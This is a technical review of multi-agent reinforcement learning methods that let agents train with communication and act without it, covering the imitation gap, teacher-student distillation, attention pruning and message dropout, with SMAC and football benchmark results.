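People can learn to use some learned codes, at least in small tasks. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) trained agents to choose messages from a fixed set of learned vectors, called prototypes, and then added people to the teams. In a search game with one agent, people learned the prototype code faster and better than a code of arbitrary symbols. A likely reason is that prototypes for related situations can lie close together, so learning one helps with the next, while arbitrary symbols have to be memorized one by one. In a Traffic Junction where drivers could not see other cars, teams performed best and the human player's mental load was lowest when messages were sent at a moderate frequency. When only agents played the easy version, cutting messages to 28% of time steps lowered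 success only from 99.3% to 98.3%. Even when people can read a message, the agents' teammates may not act on it, as in the payoff-table games, so its effect still has to be tested.

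## Can agents train with messages and then act without them?

*MUTE* removes most of a team's messages. Other methods let agents communicate during training and aim to remove all messages afterwards, so that each agent acts on its own history. A team trained this way cannot outperform the best decentralized policies, but training with messages may bring it closer to their performance. The main risk is that agents learn behaviour with messages that they cannot reproduce without them.

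### The imitation gap

Suppose a reward of 1 lies behind one of two doors, chosen at random in each episode, and the other door hides nothing. An agent can open a door at once, or first pay 0.1 to peek and learn which door is right. Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, use this example to show how imitation fails. A teacher that can see the answer never peeks, and scores 1. The student can't see the answer, and it learns by minimizing the cross-entropy between the teacher's actions and its own probabilities:

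$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log q_{\text{left}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log q_{\text{right}}$$

The teacher never peeks, and the student's three probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability the student gives to peeking raises the loss. The loss is lowest when the student gives each door a probability of one half, so it guesses and scores 0.5. A student that peeked every time would score 0.9, the best possible for an agent that starts out uninformed. The imitation gap is therefore 0.5, of which 0.1 is the unavoidable reduction in score from peeking and 0.4 comes from copying the wrong teacher.

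Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the general rule. If $s$ is the full state and $o$ is what the student sees of it, the best imitator follows

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) \mid o\big]$$

which is the teacher's behaviour averaged over all the states that look the same to the student. They use "imitation gap" for the difference between the two policies, whereas the figures above measure the return that this difference costs.

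More examples from the same teacher don't help, because none of them shows the act of looking. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) proves this for vision models, where the teacher receives the relevant part of an image and the student would have to call a tool to zoom in on it. If looking reduces the reward by $c$, a student that never looks earns at most 0.5 and one that always looks earns $1-c$.

Imitation can also fail when the agent can't peek. In another version of the game, without peeking, the left door gives a reward of 2 when it is correct. A student that copies the teacher still opens each door half the time and gets an average reward of 0.75, while always opening the left door would give 1. The teacher's actions show which door is correct but not how large the reward is.

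Weihs and colleagues describe a case where copying a teacher is worse than doing nothing. Door 1 always pays 1 but opens only with a fixed code that the agent must discover. Of three other doors, one pays 2 and the other two pay −2, and the good one changes from episode to episode. The teacher knows which door is good and opens it. The student doesn't know, so copying the teacher leads it to open one of the three at random, which earns −0.67 on average. Further training on reward may not fix this, because the student would have to abandon those doors and then find the code by chance.

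A team that communicates in training can be a teacher of this kind. In Hallway with two corridors of four squares, both agents must enter the goal on the same move. Agents that know each other's positions enter as soon as the more distant one can. An agent that starts beside the goal therefore enters on move 1, 2, 3 or 4 equally often, depending on where its teammate started. If two students that see only their own positions reproduce these frequencies, their entry moves coincide in only 84 of 256 cases, or 33%. They could win every game by always entering on move 4, but the communicating team never demonstrates that plan because it gains nothing by waiting.

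The gap disappears if the teacher's action depends only on what the student can see. *RAIL* (2026) states this sufficient condition formally. Changing either the student's training or the teacher can bring them closer to meeting it.

### Closing the gap

Weihs and colleagues change the student's training. Their method, ADVISOR, combines an imitation loss $L_{IL}$ with an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss $L_{RL}$:

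$$L = w(s)\, L_{IL} + (1 - w(s))\, L_{RL}$$

A separate network is trained to reproduce the teacher's actions from the student's observations. The weight on imitation, $w$, is close to 1 where this network succeeds and close to 0 where it fails, so that the student learns from reward there instead. In the door game, the network can't predict the teacher's door before a peek but can afterwards. The student can therefore learn from reward to peek, and from the teacher which door to open next. ADVISOR outperformed imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone and simpler mixtures of the two across 13 tasks, including a cooperative one in which agents with limited sight spread out over landmarks.

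Li, Xie and Lu change the teacher instead. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The teacher acts and collects data.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the teacher, which can see the full state.
3. The student imitates the improved teacher.
4. The teacher goes back to the student's policy.

The last step stops the teacher from drifting into behaviour the student cannot follow. They prove that if the teacher learns by a standard form of policy update, the student improves as if it had learned directly from reward. The teacher still helps, because a learner that sees the state gets a less noisy signal from the reward. In practice, they replace the complete reset with a penalty that keeps the teacher slightly ahead of the student.

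Imitation is appealing because it is fast. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes controlled comparisons on simulated robot tasks in which copying an expert that had extra information converged faster than reinforcement learning without that information. Imitation also spares the student from learning by trial and error on complex inputs such as camera images.

### Teachers for a whole team

Several methods apply this idea to value decomposition. IGM-DA (Hong, Jin and Tang, 2022) gives the teachers the full state and the students their usual partial observations. The students learn partly through DAgger, which trains them on the actions the teacher would take in situations the students themselves have reached. In CTDS, from Zhao and colleagues, the teachers have unlimited sight range, and the students learn to reproduce the teachers' action values. PTDE, from Chen and colleagues, first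 trains a network that combines the state with each agent's observation into information tailored to that agent, then trains the students in a second stage.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested the first two in *Is Centralized Training with Decentralized Execution Framework Centralized Enough for MARL?* The table gives win rates over five runs on three SMAC battles. In the last battle, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, eight Protoss units fight nine others.

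| Method | 5 marines against 6 | Corridor | 3s5z_vs_3s6z |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 43% | 70% | 24% |
| IGM-DA, teacher | 31% | 0% | 6% |
| IGM-DA, student | 54% | 0% | 18% |
| CTDS, teacher | 55% | 36% | 69% |
| CTDS, student | 51% | 34% | 57% |

The weak results came mostly from the teachers, and little from students failing to match them. CTDS students came within 12 points of their teachers in every case, and IGM-DA students never did worse than theirs. On Corridor, CTDS teachers that could see the whole map won about half as often as QMIX agents with ordinary sight, though the CTDS results varied widely between runs.

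*CoDiMAD* (2026) uses a similar approach for robots that coordinate without communication. Its student is a diffusion model, a network that generates actions by gradually removing noise and can represent several distinct options. This helps when a teacher sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, because a student that averaged the two would drive into the obstacle. A diffusion model does not supply missing information, so in the door game it would still open a random door.

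### TACO: replacing messages with reconstructions

A teacher with the full state need not exchange any messages. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation*, start from agents that do communicate and gradually replace what they receive with their own guesses. In their method, TACO, agent $i$ uses attention to combine its teammates' internal vectors into a message $v_i$. A small network also produces a reconstruction $\hat{v}_i$ of that message from the agent's own history. The agent acts on a mixture of the two:

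$$\bar{v}_i = \alpha\, \hat{v}_i + (1 - \alpha)\, v_i$$

The weight $\alpha$ usually rises linearly from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The agents learn with QMIX and an added loss, the squared distance between $v_i$ and $\hat{v}_i$. This added loss also trains the attention layers, so training favours messages that are easy to reconstruct as well as useful.

The choice of attention came from an experiment on the StarCraft II battle MMM2. Giving QMIX agents the full state did not help, giving them the average of their teammates' vectors helped a little, and giving them an attention-weighted combination of those vectors helped a lot. The attention-weighted vector was also the easiest of the three to reconstruct, presumably because units attend to neighbours whose surroundings they can partly see.

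In the harder SMAC battles, TACO's agents matched or beat a version of QMIX that still used attention messages during execution. They also beat it on three SMACv2 maps, where the communicating team must have learned less well. Li and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction loss helped TACO's agents extract relevant information.

TACO-Leap, a variant used to test the gradual change, keeps $\alpha$ at 0 throughout training and so switches to reconstructions all at once. On MMM2 it learned less efficiently than TACO and ended with lower performance. The test covers only one map with four runs per method, but the result is plausible because TACO-Leap's agents never practise acting on their own reconstructions.

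However, phasing out messages gradually does not guarantee that agents gradually stop depending on them. In the coin game, let the message be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Agent 2's history contains no information about the coin, so the reconstruction with the smallest squared error is always 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the mixture is 0.55 for heads and 0.45 for tails, which a network can still tell apart. Agent 2 can therefore keep inferring the coin's result from the mixture until $\alpha$ reaches 1, when its score falls to 0.5.

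Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit, warning that the method may fail when agents' histories or observations are entirely unrelated. Wittner reports that performance stays comparable to that of communicating agents as long as trajectories are not entirely independent. That condition is too weak, because two drones may see almost the same scene and still each have one fact the other needs. Each agent has to be able to infer the particular fact that affects its decision.

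### CADP: turning attention inward

Zhou and colleagues' own method, CADP (centralized advising and decentralized pruning), dates from 2023, and a conference version followed in 2025. It needs no separate student. Each agent attends to the current observations of the whole team, including its own, and receives the weighted sum $z_i = \sum_j c_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is agent $j$'s value vector. The agent combines $z_i$ with the output of its usual recurrent network to value its actions. Late in training, after about three-quarters of the steps on SMAC, a pruning loss starts to push each agent's attention towards itself:

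$$L_p = \sum_i D_{KL}\big(c_i \,\|\, e_i\big)$$

Here $e_i$ puts all the weight on agent $i$. As written, this distance is always infinite, because a softmax gives every teammate some weight and $e_i$ gives them none. A working version therefore has to smooth $e_i$ or swap the two arguments. Swapping them gives $-\log c_{ii}$, which is 1.39 when an agent gives itself a quarter of the attention and 0.01 when it gives itself 99%. When almost all the weight is on $v_i$, $z_i$ is nearly equal to $v_i$, and the agent can use $v_i$ alone at execution.

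The Q-learning loss stays active while the pruning loss takes effect, so the team can change its strategy if the old one depended on messages. A fixed teacher cannot change its strategy in this way. The table shows win rates on SMAC without and with CADP, over five runs.

| Base method | 5 marines against 6 | Corridor | 3s5z_vs_3s6z |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 54% → 66% | 65% → 72% | 25% → 85% |
| QMIX | 43% → 68% | 70% → 84% | 24% → 93% |
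| QPLEX | 57% → 73% | 20% → 37% | 8% → 96% |
| MAPPO | 85% → 97% | 96% → 98% | 35% → 90% |

The average win rate improved in every case, most of all on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. The standard deviation on that map was 36 points for QMIX and 39 for MAPPO, so some runs had learned to win and others had not. CADP seems to have made success more reliable. The baselines were also weak, since Yu and colleagues' IPPO agents won 83% of games on this map without messages even in training. Training length, settings or the version of the game may explain why the baselines did worse.

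Zhou and colleagues' account of the same battle shows that a silencing test can mislead. After 3 million steps, the communicating team had learned to send one Zealot, a melee unit, to lure the main enemy force away while the others destroyed the rest. Without messages, the same networks sent a decoy that died too early, and the team almost never won. After another 0.5 million steps with the pruning loss, the agents carried out the plan without messages, so the task did not require the messages they had depended on.

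Methods that only reduce communication don't produce this result. Zhou and colleagues trained NDQ and GACML, another method that cuts messages, then blocked all messages at execution. NDQ won 38%, 42% and 0% of games on the three maps and GACML won 46%, 30% and 32%, mostly no better than plain QMIX.

### Gains where no information was missing

CADP also helped in two Google Research Football drills, where every player already observes the full state. In a drill with three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, QMIX scored 58% and CADP 79%. In a counterattack drill, QMIX scored 24% and CADP 56%. Both differences are more than twice the uncertainty from the five runs. TACO also improved on QMIX and VDN in football.

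These gains must come from easier learning, and the extra layers may explain part of them. CADP adds a direct path from the current observation to the action values that bypasses the recurrent network. Attention also lets one player's errors train the shared layers on its teammates' observations, which describe the same scene from other positions. Tuning may also matter. Zhou and colleagues tried several weights for the pruning loss and chose one for each drill, while all methods used the same values for the settings they shared.

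On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, starting the pruning loss at step 0 instead of step 3.5 million hardly changed the final win rate. Zhou and colleagues think the Q-learning loss dominates until the team has learned to play, so the agents could still communicate early on. The result would also be expected if the benefit came mainly from the added network. Training a team with the same layers, but with each agent attending only to itself from the first step, would separate these explanations.

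### DDCA: a teacher that expects to lose its messages

DDCA (decentralized distillation of centralized agents), from Wojtala and colleagues, trains a communicating teacher and a separate student at the same time. The teacher is POTIE, a QMIX team whose agents exchange recurrent memories through a Transformer. These memories summarize each agent's whole history, whereas agents in CADP share only current observations. The Transformer's output layer starts with zero weights, so the team begins as ordinary QMIX and gradually starts using messages.

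The student has no Transformer. For each agent, it learns to pick the teacher's best action $a^*$ from the agent's own history $h_i$ by minimizing $-\log \pi_i(a^* \mid h_i)$. CTDS instead copies every action value, which Wojtala and colleagues argue is harder than copying the best action. In their experiments, copying values performed worse.

Two corrections aim to close the imitation gap. The first mixes the data. For each step, the whole team follows the teacher with probability

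$$p_t = \max\big(\epsilon,\ \epsilon^{\,t/T}\big)$$

and otherwise follows the student. On Hallway, $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and $T$ is 1.2 million of the 2 million steps. The teacher therefore decides 61% of the time after 200,000 steps, 22% after 600,000, and 5% from step $T$ onward. Both networks thus learn about the situations that the student's own mistakes lead to.

The second changes the teacher's learning target. Instead of always valuing the next situation by the teacher's best action, DDCA uses the teacher's choice half the time and the student's choice the other half. Suppose the door game has two moves, in which the agent first peeks or waits and then opens a door. Ordinary targets value waiting at 1 and peeking at 0.9, so the teacher waits. If the student's guess after waiting is right half the time, the corrected value of waiting is

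$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

Peeking is still worth 0.9, because afterwards both teacher and student open the right door. The teacher now prefers to peek, and the student can copy that. In Hallway, entering is likewise worth less at a moment when the uninformed students would not all enter.

The table shows win rates at the end of training, averaged over five runs. The figures are not comparable with Zhou and colleagues' because of the shortened time limits on SMAC. In 6h_vs_8z, six Hydralisks, which attack from a distance, face eight Zealots.

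| Task | QMIX | CADP | DDCA | POTIE, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 9.7% | 12.4% | 80.4% | 96.1% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 56.2% | 79.0% | 90.5% | 85.6% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 18.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 84.8% |
| 10 Zerg units against 11 (SMACv2) | 24.5% | 14.9% | 27.9% | 34.8% |

DDCA's most striking result is on Hallway, where the 13 other CTDE methods had failed. Wojtala and colleagues describe its score there as almost 100%, but their table gives 80.4% with a standard deviation of 22.5 points, so some runs fell well short. Hallway can be solved without messages, so the result shows that communicating teachers can help a team find a message-free plan, but not that DDCA can replace missing information.

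Success on Hallway also depended on the settings. With the values Wojtala and colleagues used for StarCraft, four of five runs solved the task, and with many other values only three did. Training targets also had to use the teacher's choice at least 20% of the time. The comparison with CADP is uneven, because they tuned DDCA's schedule on Hallway but used two SMACv2 maps to choose when CADP's pruning starts. Starting at step 0 worked best on those maps, but on Hallway it may have discouraged CADP's agents from communicating before they had learned anything.

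On the 6h_vs_8z map, DDCA did worse than the same method without its corrections, and about as well as CADP. Its results varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points against CADP's 8. The corrected target seems to have held back learning there. It values the next step by the student's choices, and when the student could copy the teacher anyway, using a half-trained student's choices only makes the teacher's estimates worse. On the Zerg map, DDCA's lead over QMIX was no larger than the variation between runs.

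On easier maps, plain imitation usually matched the communicating team without the corrections. Plain imitation also worked when MASIA was the teacher. With VDN, CADP did better than plain imitation of POTIE on the easier SMAC maps and about as well on SMACv2. With QMIX, the two were similar except on one map, where imitation did better. CADP with QPLEX usually did no better than QPLEX alone, although Zhou and colleagues had reported large gains for that combination.

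### When the channel sometimes works

Many real teams can communicate only some of the time, so their agents should be able to use messages when they arrive and still act well when they don't. Kim, Cho and Sung (2019) proposed message dropout, which deletes some messages at random during training so that agents learn to act with and without them.

Agents need to be able to recognize a missing message. Take the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and suppose that a lost message also arrives as 0. If the channel loses 20% of messages, a 0 means heads more often than tails, because a lost message about heads (18% of episodes) is more common than tails (10%). Agent 2 then does best by always answering "heads", which scores 0.9 and makes the channel worthless. If a flag marks lost messages, agent 2 can trust a real 0 and answer "heads" only when the message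 is missing, which scores

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.98$$

The agents could also solve the problem by learning a different number for tails.

In *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2022) replace missing messages with predictions. Their method, MARO, trains policies that take every agent's observations as input, along with a recurrent network that predicts how each observation will change at the next step. At execution, each agent runs its own copy of the network and uses the predictions in place of any observations it doesn't receive. TACO's agents also estimate what their teammates would have sent, but MARO's agents use the real observations whenever they arrive.

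The table shows average returns with QMIX over three training runs; higher is better. The chance of receiving a teammate's observation varies randomly between 0 and 1 from episode to episode. In HearSee, one agent knows where a landmark is but not where it is itself, and the other sees both agents but not the landmark. In SpreadXY-4, some agents observe only horizontal positions and others only vertical ones.

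| Training | HearSee | SpreadXY-4 | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own observations only | −62.2 | −1,133 | 0.55 |
| All observations, with zeros for missing ones at execution | −67.4 | −1,146 | 0.25 |
| Message dropout | −29.2 | −1,025 | 0.58 |
| Message dropout with flags | −29.1 | −1,014 | 0.59 |
| MARO | −28.8 | −850 | 0.44 |

On all three tasks, agents that trained with a perfect channel did worse than agents that never had one. Message dropout closed most or all of that gap, and flags added little. MARO matched or beat every alternative in 22 of 24 combinations of task and learning algorithm. It was weak in the foraging game when few messages arrived, probably because its policies had never had to act mainly on predictions. Adding message dropout to MARO's training raised the foraging score from 0.44 to 0.60. Dropout did not help in every task, so Santos and colleagues treat it as a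 setting to tune.

MARO often did at least as well as agents with only their own observations, even when the channel was closed. The comparison favours MARO because all agents could share everything at the first step, and in HearSee one message is enough to tell the second agent where the landmark is. Santos and colleagues also left out several standard particle and foraging scenarios because sharing observations over a perfect channel had brought no advantage there. This is further evidence that many common tasks do not need messages.

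*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) adds a model of channel failures to training. The model marks each message as intact or lost, and an extra reward encourages actions that depend on intact messages and discourages actions that depend on lost ones. In a predator-and-prey task, MADDPG agents trained with a perfect channel scored 75.9 when no messages were lost and 1.5 under the heaviest losses. Under the same two conditions, agents trained with 20% dropout scored 70.3 and 68.7, and agents trained with the new method scored 134.7 and 138.0. The standard deviations are about as large as the averages, but the drop from 75.9 to 1.5 is clear.

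The no-communication baseline in that study is unusable because its score rises from 5.2 to 71.2 as the channel gets worse, although the channel should not affect a team that sends nothing. The results therefore show that dropout protects a team that relies on messages, but not how much the messages helped. Designers who know how the channel will fail can improve on uniform dropout. Training with the same pattern of message losses as the test improved the score on a landmark task under medium losses from −127.6 to −98.0.

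Wojtala and colleagues also broke links between POTIE's agents and found that they still performed well with up to 60% of connections down. They tested this on SMAC and SMACv2, where a team may need few messages anyway.

### Learning a language and never using it

Communication might also help training by teaching agents what to notice. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained agents with MAPPO while teaching them a small language for describing what they see. In their main task, four predators on an 18 × 18 grid hunt two prey, and each predator sees only a 5 × 5 area. A hand-written program labels each observation with a phrase such as "Prey North". One loss trains the agent to produce the right phrase, and another trains it to give matching observations and phrases similar internal vectors. Both losses also update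 the layers that process the agent's observations.

Two comparisons separate the effect of learning the language from the effect of exchanging messages. Agents that learned the language but never communicated caught prey more successfully than agents that neither learned it nor communicated. When two teams both received perfect messages from the labelling program, the team that had learned the language also did better. The first comparison is the cleaner evidence of a benefit confined to training, because neither team receives anything from its teammates when it acts.

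The result comes from one task with seven runs per method, and the benefit may have little to do with language itself. The network learns from the labels that the prey's direction matters, while agents without labels must discover this from reward. Training the network to predict the prey's direction without words might help as much, but Toquebiau and colleagues did not test this.

They also formed teams from agents that had trained separately. Teams that never communicated lost little performance when mixed, while teams with self-taught codes did clearly worse. Agents that give up messages therefore no longer need a partner that uses the same code, but they lose any information a teammate could send them.
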